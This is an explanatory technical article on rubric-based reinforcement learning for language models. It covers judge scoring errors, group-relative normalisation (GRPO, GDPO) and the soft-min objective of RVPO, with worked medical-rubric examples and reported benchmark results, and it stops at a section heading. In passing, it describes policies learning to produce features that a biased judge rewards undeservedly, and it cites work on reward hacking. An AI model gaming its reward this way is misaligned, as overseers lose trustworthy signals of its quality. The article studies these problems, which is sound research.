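# Reward-model noise and soft-min objectives in reinforcement learning from rubric feedback

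## Background: rubrics, judges and group-relative training

Reinforcement learning from rubric feedback trains language models on tasks that have no answer key. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to the same prompt. A second AI model, the judge, scores each response against a rubric, which is a checklist of requirements called criteria. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that it produces more responses like the ones that scored well.

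Judges make mistakes, so the policy learns partly from wrong scores. The effect of a wrong score depends on how the algorithm combines scores across criteria. Averaging dilutes it, but a newer kind of objective, the soft-min, gives extra weight to the criteria on which a response scores lowest, including any scored low by mistake.

### From rubric to reward

Teachers used rubrics long before researchers trained language models with them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics ranging from a single overall grade to "atomic" criteria that a grader answers with yes or no. Rubric training mostly uses yes-or-no criteria.

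Training doesn't need a rubric when a program can check the answer, by comparing a mathematical result with the key or running tests on code. Rewards based on such checks drove much of the recent progress in reasoning models, as Wolfe recounts in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, but they only work for tasks with checkable outcomes. A program can't check an answer to a question about chest pain in this way, because many different answers are good. One option is a reward model trained on human preferences between responses. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that these models overfit to superficial features like length and formatting and need large numbers of comparisons. They instead had a strong language model write a rubric for each prompt, using a reference answer, and derived the reward from that rubric.

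Suppose a man of 58 writes that for the past week his chest has felt tight when he climbs the stairs, that it passes when he rests, and that he wants to know what to do. A rubric in the style of Gunjal and colleagues, with their weights for each category, might look like this:

| No. | Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names reduced blood flow to the heart (angina) as a possible cause | Essential | 1.0 |
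| 2 | Tells him to get a medical assessment the same day | Essential | 1.0 |
| 3 | Tells him to call an ambulance if the pain comes on at rest or does not fade | Essential | 1.0 |
| 4 | Lists breathlessness, sweating and pain spreading to the arm or jaw as warning signs | Important | 0.7 |
| 5 | Tells him to avoid exertion until a doctor has seen him | Important | 0.7 |
| 6 | Asks about smoking, blood pressure and diabetes | Important | 0.7 |
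| 7 | Explains that a doctor will probably record an electrocardiogram | Important | 0.7 |
| 8 | Avoids presenting any diagnosis as certain | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| 9 | Mentions a cause outside the heart, such as acid reflux | Optional | 0.3 |
| 10 | Uses plain language | Optional | 0.3 |

For each criterion the judge returns 1 (met) or 0 (unmet). The reward is the weighted mean of the marks:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j}$$

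Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response, $M$ the number of criteria, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ the mark on it.

The weights in the table add up to 7.3. A response that meets every criterion except 3 leaves out when the man should call an ambulance, and it earns 6.3/7.3, or 0.86. Under the weighted mean, a response earns the same reward if it misses only criteria 5 and 9, the advice to rest and the possibility of reflux. Soft-min is meant to prevent this kind of trade-off.

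A criterion about undesirable behaviour can describe either avoiding the fault or the fault itself. Criterion 8 describes avoiding a fault (false certainty), so meeting it adds to the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) allows criteria that describe the fault itself. These have a negative weight, and the response earns the absolute value of that weight when the judge marks the fault as absent.

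Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one grade from 1 to 10, which did best in their tests. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than models trained on grades from a judge without a rubric. However, an algorithm can find a response's weakest criterion only if the judge marks each criterion separately.

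### Group-relative training

A reward of 0.86 means little by itself. On an easy question it may be below what the policy usually manages, and on a hard one far above. Some older methods train a second network to predict the reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops that network and compares responses to the same prompt with each other. DeepSeek's R1 model made the combination of GRPO and automatic checks popular, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks. It works as follows:

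1. The policy writes $G$ responses to one prompt. Each response is a rollout, and the $G$ rollouts together are a group. Gunjal and colleagues used $G = 16$.
2. The judge marks every rollout, which yields the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$.
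5. It updates the policy so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative one less probable. A cap on the size of each step, and usually a penalty for drifting from the original model, keep the change small.

In a group of four responses with rewards 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first response more likely and the last less likely, and the two in the middle have no effect. If all four rewards were equal, whether 0.9 or 0.1, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

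### Summing first or normalising first

A rubric of ten criteria produces ten streams of marks. Each stream is a reward channel for as long as the algorithm keeps it separate. GRPO merges the channels at once. It adds up the rewards $R_j$ of a rollout and normalises the total:

$$A_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} R_j - \mu_{\text{total}}}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

The weighted mean and the weighted sum give the same normalised rewards, because they differ only by a factor shared by every rollout in the group, and the normalisation cancels that factor.

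Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, reverse the order. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each channel within the group before combining anything. The normalised value is the rollout's Z-score on that channel:

$$Z_j = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad A_{\text{GDPO}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} Z_j$$

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) give the average form in *RVPO*, the Apple paper that proposes soft-min for this kind of training. Liu and colleagues write a sum instead, then normalise again across the whole batch of prompts. For a fixed number of channels, the average and the sum differ only by a constant factor, which the batch normalisation removes.

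The order matters even with two criteria. Let four rollouts differ only on criterion 3 (when to call an ambulance, weight 1.0) and criterion 10 (plain language, weight 0.3):

| Rollout | Reward on 3 | Reward on 10 | Sum | GRPO advantage | Z-score on 3 | Z-score on 10 | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.67 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.67 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
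| C | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | +1.25 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

GRPO gives a higher advantage to A, which gives the ambulance advice in medical jargon, than to B, which is easy to read but omits the advice. GDPO gives them equal advantages. The weights have no effect in GDPO because dividing each channel by its own standard deviation rescales a reward of 0 or 0.3 to the same range as a reward of 0 or 1. Montero and colleagues point this out about their own standard set-up, which applies the weights before normalisation. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying the Z-scores by the weights afterwards. How much this matters in practice is unclear. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the category labels from their rubrics, the trained policy scored 38.8% on a HealthBench subset, compared with 37.2% with the labels.

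The case for normalising first rests partly on rewards with very different scales. In one task, where the policy learns to call software tools, a correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and a format reward is 0 or 1. Montero and colleagues found that under GRPO the larger reward drowned out the smaller, and formatting did not improve until step 25. Liu and colleagues add that summing first throws information away. Suppose there are two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards. If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the other earns both, they are still −0.71 and +0.71, whereas the summed Z-scores double to −1.41 and +1.41. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G - 1$; the table above divides by $G$.)

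The benefit is less clear for rubrics, whose yes-or-no criteria already share a scale, apart from their weights. In the medical runs of Montero and colleagues, averaged over five training seeds, the best GDPO checkpoints scored 0.178, 0.192 and 0.207 on HealthBench for policies of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. GRPO on the weighted mean scored 0.179, 0.213 and 0.232. Soft-min still builds on GDPO because finding a rollout's lowest channel requires a common scale.

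That scale is relative, so a low Z-score means that a rollout did worse on a criterion than the other rollouts in its group. If all sixteen responses to the man with chest pain omit the ambulance advice, they all have a Z-score of zero on criterion 3, and criterion 3 provides no training signal about the policy's most serious weakness.

### Wrong marks and wrong criteria

Reward-model noise here is the gap between the mark a judge gives and the mark the response deserves on the criterion as written. A false fail, which most papers call a false negative, occurs when the judge marks a met criterion as unmet. For example, the response tells the man when to call an ambulance, but the judge overlooks the sentence. A false pass, or false positive, occurs when the judge marks an unmet criterion as met. Criterion 4 lists three warning signs, for instance, but a judge may accept a response that mentions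 only sweating.

When a criterion describes a fault, a false pass lowers the reward instead of raising it, so a good response can be penalized. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical rubrics, a grader marked the fault "failure to seek information" as present even where it had written in its reasoning that nothing was missing.

Gupta and Joshi write the deserved mark as $r^*$ and the mark actually given as $\tilde{r}$. The false-pass rate is $\rho^+ = P(\tilde{r}=1 \mid r^*=0)$ and the false-fail rate is $\rho^- = P(\tilde{r}=0 \mid r^*=1)$. If errors depend on nothing except the deserved mark, the average mark is

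$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) added false passes at a rate of 10% and false fails at a rate of 20% to the rewards in mathematics training. At those rates, a correct response gets an average reward of 0.8 instead of 1, and an incorrect one gets 0.1 instead of 0. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but correct responses still get the higher reward on average. The reward favours incorrect responses only when the two rates add up to more than 100%.

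This result assumes random error, meaning error unrelated to the content of the response. A judge that overlooks the ambulance advice in one response out of ten, whatever the wording, errs at random. Systematic error depends on some feature of the response. For example, the judge might overlook the advice whenever it comes in the last line, or give credit for it whenever the word "emergency" appears. Wolfe lists known systematic biases of AI judges, including a preference for longer responses and for the judge's own output.

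Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random from systematic error because the two affect training differently. Random error rates stay constant as the policy changes, but systematic error rates can change, since the policy can learn to produce a feature that earns undeserved credit or avoid one that loses deserved credit. An error rate measured before training may therefore be out of date a few hundred steps later. To study this cleanly, they chose arithmetic problems, where a program can compute the deserved mark for every response. No such program exists for the chest-pain question, so checking the judge there requires physicians or other, better judges.

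A badly written rubric is a separate problem. If criterion 3 required the words "call 911", a judge would be right to fail a response that tells a British patient to ring 999, but the low mark would not reflect the quality of the advice. The rubric may also lack a criterion it needs. None of the ten above penalises a response that suggests borrowing a neighbour's heart pills. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, state the difference most exactly, though for software. They treat the rubric as a sample from the full set of requirements that a task really has. Item-sampling error occurs when the rubric omits a requirement or includes a criterion that does not belong in the set. Rating error occurs when the judge gives a wrong verdict on a criterion in the rubric. Gupta and Joshi note that a better judge fixes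 only rating error.

Rubric errors seem common even when experts write the criteria. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, used five AI models to look for flaws in 1,135 physician-written criteria from HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinical conversations. By majority vote, 55.9% of the criteria were too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, and 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the prompt implied. These figures are uncertain because the models agreed poorly about which criteria were flawed (average kappa was 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the flaw, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the same models agreed closely, at 0.74 to 0.88, on whether responses met the criteria. Agreement between judges on whether responses meet a rubric's criteria is therefore no evidence that the rubric is sound.

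Dixit and Hosseini also show that the wording of a rubric can change scores even without judging errors. They split criteria of the form "at least one of the following" into separate items and had the same judge regrade the same responses. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, though the ranking of the models did not change. The physicians may have intended the original wording.

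Suppose a response to the man with chest pain gets its lowest Z-score on criterion 3. The response may never mention an ambulance, or it may mention one in the last line and the judge missed it. Montero and colleagues concede that soft-min puts extra weight on that criterion's channel "regardless of whether this reflects policy weakness or reward model noise".

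## How soft-min aggregation works and why it is used

### Constraint neglect

Averaging lets a response make up for a missed essential criterion with points from others, as in the chest-pain rubric. Montero and colleagues call the resulting failure "constraint neglect", in which the policy gets better at easy criteria and ignores strict ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls the same trade-off in weighted-sum rubrics "compensation".

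GDPO's normalisation does not prevent it. Suppose the policy writes ten responses to the man with chest pain. Eight tell him when to call an ambulance (criterion 3), two list all three warning signs (criterion 4), and all ten use plain language (criterion 10). On criterion 3, the eight that meet it have a Z-score of +0.5 and the two that fail it have −2. On criterion 4 the two that meet it have +2 and the other eight have −0.5. On criterion 10 everyone has 0. Two of the ten responses then look like this:

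| Response | Z-score on 3 | Z-score on 4 | Z-score on 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lists the warning signs, omits the ambulance advice | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| B: gives the ambulance advice, omits the warning signs | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

GDPO gives both an advantage of zero, although A leaves out the advice that matters most.

A policy can keep neglecting a constraint even when every mark is correct. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy to assemble programs that label multiples of 3 "Fizz", multiples of 11 "Buzz" and multiples of both "FizzBuzz". Sixty automatic checks covered the inputs from 1 to 60, of which only 33 is a multiple of both 3 and 11. The reward was the share of checks passed. After 153,600 sampled programs, the policy passed 98.07% of checks on average but had only a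 0.03% chance of passing the check on 33.

Lu and Jiang (2026) show in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that a small training step improves an objective if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score across the policy's responses, and makes it worse if the covariance is negative. Easy objectives can dominate the combined score and leave a harder one with a covariance near or below zero. One remedy is to make the combined score depend more on the objectives on which a response scores poorly.

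### The soft-min formula

Reward-Variance Policy Optimization, or RVPO, does this by keeping GDPO's Z-scores and replacing their mean with a soft-min:

$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\right)$$

$M$ and $Z_j$ are defined as in GDPO's formula, and $k > 0$ is the risk coefficient. The exponential turns low Z-scores into large numbers, so the channels with the lowest scores dominate the sum. The logarithm and the factor $-1/k$ then return the result to the scale of the Z-scores.

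As $k$ approaches 0, $A$ approaches the mean of the Z-scores, which is GDPO's advantage. As $k$ grows without limit, $A$ approaches the lowest Z-score, which is hard-min. For $k$ in between, $A$ lies between the lowest score and the mean, and it exceeds the lowest score by at most $(\ln M)/k$. At $k = 2$ this limit is 0.55 with three channels and 1.42 with seventeen, so the same $k$ can produce a softer minimum on a longer rubric.

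Differentiating $A$ with respect to $Z_j$ gives the weight of each channel, meaning how much the advantage changes when that channel's score changes slightly:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-kZ_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_i}}$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Under a plain mean each would be $1/M$, and dividing $w_j$ by $1/M$ gives the channel's weight share. For the two responses above, the formula produces these values:

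| $k$ | Advantage of A | Weight on criterion 3 in A | Advantage of B | Weight on criterion 4 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 33% | 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | −0.62 | 67% | −0.04 | 42% |
| 2 | −1.46 | 98% | −0.15 | 67% |
| Very large | −2 | 100% | −0.5 | 100% |

Soft-min breaks the tie in B's favour at every setting. At $k = 2$, criterion 3 has a weight share of 2.9 in response A, close to the maximum of 3. The weight on criterion 4, where A did well, is 0.03%, so A's score depends almost entirely on its mark for criterion 3.

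The weights apply to the scores, not to the passages that produced them. RVPO computes one advantage for the whole response, so a negative advantage makes all of response A less likely, including its good list of warning signs. The policy can learn which part lowered the score only through comparison with many other responses.

With yes-or-no marks, the heaviest penalties within a group fall on responses that fail criteria the others usually pass. In the example, failing criterion 3, which eight of ten responses meet, gives a Z-score of −2, while failing criterion 4, which only two meet, gives −0.5. This complicates Montero and colleagues' description of soft-min as weighting by difficulty, which they justify by saying that the lowest channel is the one the policy finds hardest.

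Before the update, RVPO normalises the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, as Liu and colleagues do. Soft-min lowers scores most on prompts where the channels disagree. Subtracting the batch average removes only the average shift, so the group of responses to one prompt can still have an average advantage below zero. Montero and colleagues point out that a shift shared by all responses to a prompt leaves their ranking unchanged. In an ordinary policy-gradient update, its effect also averages out to zero, though it adds some variance.

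### Soft-min as a penalty on variance

The "reward variance" in RVPO's name comes from an approximation. Let $\mu_Z$ be the mean of a response's Z-scores and $\sigma_Z^2$ their variance across its channels. Each score is $Z_j = \mu_Z + \delta_j$, where the deviations $\delta_j$ average zero and their squares average $\sigma_Z^2$. Taking the common factor $e^{-k\mu_Z}$ out of the sum gives

$$A = \mu_Z - \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{e^{-k\delta_1} + \dots + e^{-k\delta_M}}{M}\right)$$

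For small $y$, $e^y$ is close to $1 + y + y^2/2$. Substituting $y = -k\delta_j$ and averaging makes the linear term vanish and leaves $1 + k^2\sigma_Z^2/2$ inside the logarithm. Since $\ln(1+y)$ is close to $y$ for small $y$, the result is

$$A \approx \mu_Z - \frac{k}{2}\sigma_Z^2$$

Soft-min therefore rewards a high average and penalises unevenness, with $k$ setting the strength of the penalty. The approximation holds when $k\delta_j$ is small for every channel. For response B, whose variance is 0.17, it gives −0.042 at $k = 0.5$, against an exact value of −0.041. For response A, whose variance is 2.67, it gives −0.67 instead of −0.62. At $k = 2$ it gives A −2.67 instead of −1.46, which is below A's lowest Z-score, although a true soft-min can never fall below the lowest score. The approximation is a guide to how soft-min treats responses with fairly even scores, but it fails for responses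 with one very low score.

Montero and colleagues also tested the penalty directly, as $\mu_Z - \beta\sigma_Z^2$. They prefer soft-min because a variance computed from a few channels is a rough estimate and because the squared penalty has no upper limit. The direct penalty can also give a better response a lower score. At $\beta = 1$, their chosen value, a response with Z-scores of 0, 0 and 2 gets −0.22, while a response with three zeros gets 0. Soft-min at $k = 2$ gives the better response +0.20. Because soft-min's weights are always positive, raising one score while the others stay the same never lowers the advantage. In a sweep over $\beta$ with the 7-billion-parameter policy, benchmark scores rose and fell irregularly, though each setting had only one training run.

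### Related ways to stop compensation

Optimisation researchers used a similar idea before RVPO. Tchebycheff scalarisation, which turns several objectives into one number, minimises the largest weighted distance from an ideal point. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) replaces that maximum with a smooth approximation based on the same log-sum-exp function as soft-min. Its smoothing parameter $\mu$ corresponds to $1/k$. RVPO measures each score from the group's average instead of an ideal point, and it has no weights for the user's preferences.

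One theoretical reason to use such functions is that weighted averages cannot find every good compromise. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two objectives. Whatever the weights, one of the extreme policies gets at least 0.5 and beats the compromise. Judging each policy by its lowest score selects the compromise instead. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) make the general argument for robot control in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*. They also explain that a hard maximum has a drawback, because the direction of training can jump whenever a different objective becomes the worst. Their method makes the function sharper as training proceeds and smoother again when the objectives pull training in conflicting directions.

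Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, apply almost the same soft-min, which they call LogMin, to GDPO's Z-scores. They train language models to modify drug molecules, improving some properties while preserving others. The starting model had a success rate of 33.7%. Training it using GDPO with a plain mean reduced the rate to 9.5%, while using LogMin instead of the mean raised it to 37.3%. The difference is this large partly because a molecule counted as a success only if every targeted property improved and all the others stayed within tolerance.

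Gao and colleagues instead pair GRPO with a geometric mean, which multiplies $N$ scores and takes the $N$th root. One score near zero makes the whole product small, so the geometric mean also limits how much high scores can compensate for low ones. However, it cannot combine Z-scores, because it is undefined for negative numbers. On raw yes-or-no marks it is 1 if every mark is 1 and 0 otherwise, which makes it an all-pass reward. The drawback of that reward, as Yamashita and colleagues describe it, is that a response that meets nine criteria out of ten scores the same as one that meets none, and if no response in the group meets all ten, every advantage is zero.

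Other methods rely on the importance that the rubric assigns to each criterion:

- *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) uses a weighted mean in which hard criteria have an official weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1. Three soft criteria can still make up for a hard one.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.
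- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers grouping criteria so that a response earns credit for a group only by meeting all of it.

Soft-min needs no such labels, which is convenient when each prompt has its own rubric. But it weights a missing mention of acid reflux as heavily as missing ambulance advice if their Z-scores are equally low.

A formula designed to protect weak objectives does not always do so in training. Lu and Jiang trained models for accuracy, brevity and clarity with nine methods of combining objectives, including smooth Tchebycheff. On Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-1.5B model, smooth Tchebycheff and most of the other methods improved brevity and clarity while accuracy on mathematics problems fell from its peak. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, only linear weighting produced that pattern. RVPO's experiments all use Qwen2.5 models, so it is uncertain how much soft-min would help another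 model family.

### What RVPO achieved with ordinary judging

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 20,000 medical prompts, each with its own rubric of 5 to 17 criteria. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini marked every criterion as met or unmet. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 96 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. During training, $k$ rose from 0.5 to 2. The researchers tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) on HealthBench every 50 steps and reported the best and last scores.

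In the October 2026 revision, which averages five training seeds, the best scores at 14 billion parameters were 0.254 for soft-min, 0.243 for hard-min and 0.207 for GDPO. Soft-min clearly leads GDPO, but it is only 0.011 ahead of hard-min and 0.022 ahead of GRPO on the weighted mean. Choosing the best of six checkpoints on the benchmark itself inflates every method's score, probably most for the unstable methods.

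In the May version, Montero and colleagues reported 0.261 for soft-min and 0.215 for GDPO, with a p-value below 0.001, from one training run per method. They computed the p-value by resampling the benchmark questions, so it accounted for variation in the questions but not between training runs. The five-seed averages are slightly lower for both methods, but the gap is nearly the same, at 0.047 compared with 0.046 in the May version.

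The single runs from May give a fuller picture of how scores changed late in training. Each cell shows the best HealthBench score, followed by the score at step 300:

| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall grade | 0.154 → 0.072 | 0.193 → 0.193 | 0.234 → 0.234 |
| GRPO, weighted mean | 0.190 → 0.053 | 0.221 → 0.102 | 0.236 → 0.000 |
| GDPO | 0.192 → 0.117 | 0.198 → 0.026 | 0.215 → 0.000 |
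| Hard-min | 0.181 → 0.124 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.225 → 0.190 |
| Direct variance penalty | 0.184 → 0.011 | 0.227 → 0.178 | 0.188 → 0.163 |
| Soft-min | 0.189 → 0.147 | 0.230 → 0.204 | 0.261 → 0.236 |

Over five seeds, hard-min's final score at 7 billion parameters was 0.041, so its collapse in May was not just one unlucky run. A late decline alone does not show that an objective is optimizing for judging errors. Hard-min could be doing so because it depends entirely on the lowest mark, but GDPO, which weights all channels equally, also collapsed, as did GRPO on the weighted mean at 14 billion parameters. Montero and colleagues offer another explanation for hard-min, similar to the one Murillo-González and colleagues give, which is that training oscillates as one criterion after another becomes the lowest.

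Soft-min had the highest final score at every model size in these runs. At 14 billion parameters, it scored 0.236, barely ahead of GRPO with one overall grade, at 0.234. That GRPO run's score did not decline, so training can be stable without separate marks for each criterion.

The evidence that soft-min reduces constraint neglect comes mainly from HealthBench's five categories. In a single run at 7 billion parameters, soft-min scored lower than GDPO on communication quality (45.1% against 47.0%) but higher on completeness (15.2% against 11.1%), accuracy (33.3% against 30.0%) and context awareness (21.2% against 18.3%). This looks like the intended shift from easy criteria to hard ones. However, GRPO on the weighted mean came close to soft-min on the same three hard categories (14.2%, 31.5% and 21.1%, in the same order) and beat it on communication quality. Part of soft-min's gain may therefore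 be a recovery of what GDPO lost by normalising each channel. At 14 billion parameters, soft-min beat GDPO in all five categories.

Montero and colleagues also varied $k$ at 7 billion parameters. A constant $k$ of 5 reached the highest peak, 0.241, but ended at 0.095. Low constant values were steadier but peaked lower. Raising $k$ gradually from 0.5 to 2 peaked at 0.230 and ended at 0.204, so they chose this schedule. Schedules from 0.1 to 2 and from 0.5 to 5 also avoided a collapse, but the one from 1 to 2, which they used for their science experiments, ended at 0.000. They conclude that training should start with a low $k$. Each setting was again run only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

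Those science experiments showed no clear benefit from soft-min. Training used 20,000 graduate-level prompts, and testing used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. At 14 billion parameters, the best scores were 38.4% for soft-min, 39.4% for GDPO and 40.4% for GRPO on the weighted mean. Each score has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the test could not have detected a modest difference.

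In the tool-calling experiments, programs computed both the correctness and the format reward, so no AI judge could misread a response. Soft-min, with a constant $k$ of 1, learned the neglected format requirement faster than GDPO, which levelled off before full compliance. Accuracy on a separate function-calling benchmark was about the same for both methods. Over five runs, both averaged 71.9% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while with the 3-billion-parameter model soft-min averaged 80.4% and GDPO 80.7%.

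With rubrics, soft-min aggregates more reward channels, and each channel's score depends on how the judge reads the response. Montero and colleagues acknowledge that RVPO "may also amplify noise from unreliable reward channels", and their October revision adds an experiment in which they deliberately corrupt channels.

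## How a judging error becomes the lowest score

Suppose all sixteen responses to the man with chest pain tell him when to call an ambulance (criterion 3), but the judge overlooks that sentence in the best one. This response also meets the other nine criteria, each of which half the group fails.

A criterion that half of the group meets gives a Z-score of +1 to every response that meets it. On criterion 3, fifteen passes and one failure give the failing response −3.87. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by 16. Dividing by 15 gives −3.75.) The soft-min formula turns these scores into the following advantages, before RVPO normalises them across the batch:

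| Response | Plain mean | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 2$ | Hard-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, with the false fail | +0.51 | −0.43 | −2.72 | −3.87 |
| Best response, with correct marks | +0.90 | +0.87 | +0.75 | 0 |
| A response that meets only criterion 3 | −0.87 | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1.00 |

With correct marks, all sixteen responses pass criterion 3, so each gets a Z-score of 0 on it. In the third row, another response in the group still has the false fail, so the response shown gets +0.26 on criterion 3 and −1 on each of the other criteria.

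Under the plain mean, the false fail lowers the best response's score by 0.39, and that response still scores far above the one that gives only the ambulance advice. At $k = 2$, the same error lowers the score by 3.47, and the best response falls below the ambulance-only one.

The error also hides real weaknesses. Suppose the best response fails one of the other nine criteria, a hard one that only one response in sixteen meets. Soft-min at $k = 2$ puts 45% of its weight on that failure when criterion 3 is marked correctly, but only 0.07% when criterion 3 is falsely marked as failed.

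These numbers are calculated from RVPO's formula, not measured in an experiment. The other calculations in this section assume that marks are yes or no and that the judge errs independently on each response and each criterion, at rates that depend only on the deserved mark. Unless stated otherwise, the rates are 5% for false fails and 10% for false passes, chosen as round numbers. Real rates probably differ between criteria. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) makes a similar simplification, using one pair of rates for all its data, and lists rates that depend on difficulty as future work.

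### Normalisation gives noise the same spread as signal

Dividing a channel by its standard deviation gives it a spread of 1, whatever caused the variation. If every response meets a criterion but the judge wrongly fails 5% of them, the marks have a variance of 0.0475, all of it noise. If half of the responses meet a criterion and the judge makes no errors, the variance is 0.25. The noisy channel therefore contributes about a fifth as much variance as the informative one to an average of raw marks, but an equal amount after normalisation.

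Most channels mix the two. Let $q$ be the share of responses that really meet a criterion, and let the judge flip each mark with probability $p$. The recorded pass rate is then

$$m = q(1-p) + (1-q)p$$

As before, errors shrink the gap in average marks, here from 1 to $1-2p$. The covariance between deserved and recorded marks is therefore $(1-2p)\,q(1-q)$, and dividing by both standard deviations gives their correlation:

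$$r = (1-2p)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m(1-m)}}$$

For a hard criterion with $q = 0.1$ and a poor judge with $p = 0.25$, $m$ is 0.30 and $r$ is about 0.33. Real differences between responses therefore account for about 11% ($r^2$) of the channel's variance. The Z-scores don't show this, because a channel with perfect marks has the same spread.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a matching result for training on a single yes-or-no reward. They show that the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of incorrect ones by $J/\sigma$, where $J$ is one minus the sum of the two error rates and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. In the example, this gap is 1.09 with the poor judge and 3.33 with a perfect one, again a ratio of 0.33.

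Several studies of single-reward training found that dividing by the standard deviation causes problems in practice. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as signal plus noise and argues that the division magnifies the noise when scores are noisy and close together. Removing it improved both quality and diversity in training with a preference-based reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error in the estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards within a group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an agent fails a long task on every attempt and a tiny auxiliary reward supplies most of the variation in the group. In that case, the division by the standard deviation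 alone determined whether training collapsed.

GDPO and RVPO make this division for every criterion, so it can go wrong in many places in a rubric. The direct evidence from rubrics is more mixed. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* rescaled scores so that every criterion had the same average gap between met and unmet. With continuous scores, the share of groups it ranked entirely correctly on one benchmark fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even with true labels to guide the rescaling, partly because dividing by a small gap enlarges that criterion's noise. With yes-or-no marks, the share fell only from 31.4% to 30.7%, and on a second benchmark it rose slightly.

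Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, tested several ways of combining criteria by flipping marks on a fixed 30% of them. They compared the resulting advantages with those from a plain count of criteria met under clean marks, using cosine similarity, where 100% means the same direction. At the mildest level of corruption, the plain count kept a similarity of 52% to 69%, depending on the dataset. DIVA, which gives more weight to criteria whose scores vary more between responses, kept 40% to 60%. Part of this gap exists without corruption because the baseline is itself a plain count. But the gap widens on all four datasets when marks are flipped, as one would expect of a method that treats variation as information.

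*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports four failed attempts to train a search agent with separate Z-scores for correctness, grounding, cost and other channels. Verma blames correlated channels and a diluted correctness signal. This is weak evidence about noise because one run was unstable, another ran out of memory, and Verma's diagnosis concerns how the channels relate to each other rather than judging errors.

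Knowing a channel's error rates does not help at this stage. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* corrects a noisy reward by subtracting the false-pass rate and dividing by one minus the two error rates. Applying that correction to a channel's raw marks in RVPO would not change the Z-scores, because normalisation cancels any constant that the whole group shares.

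### The lowest Z-score is not the weakest objective

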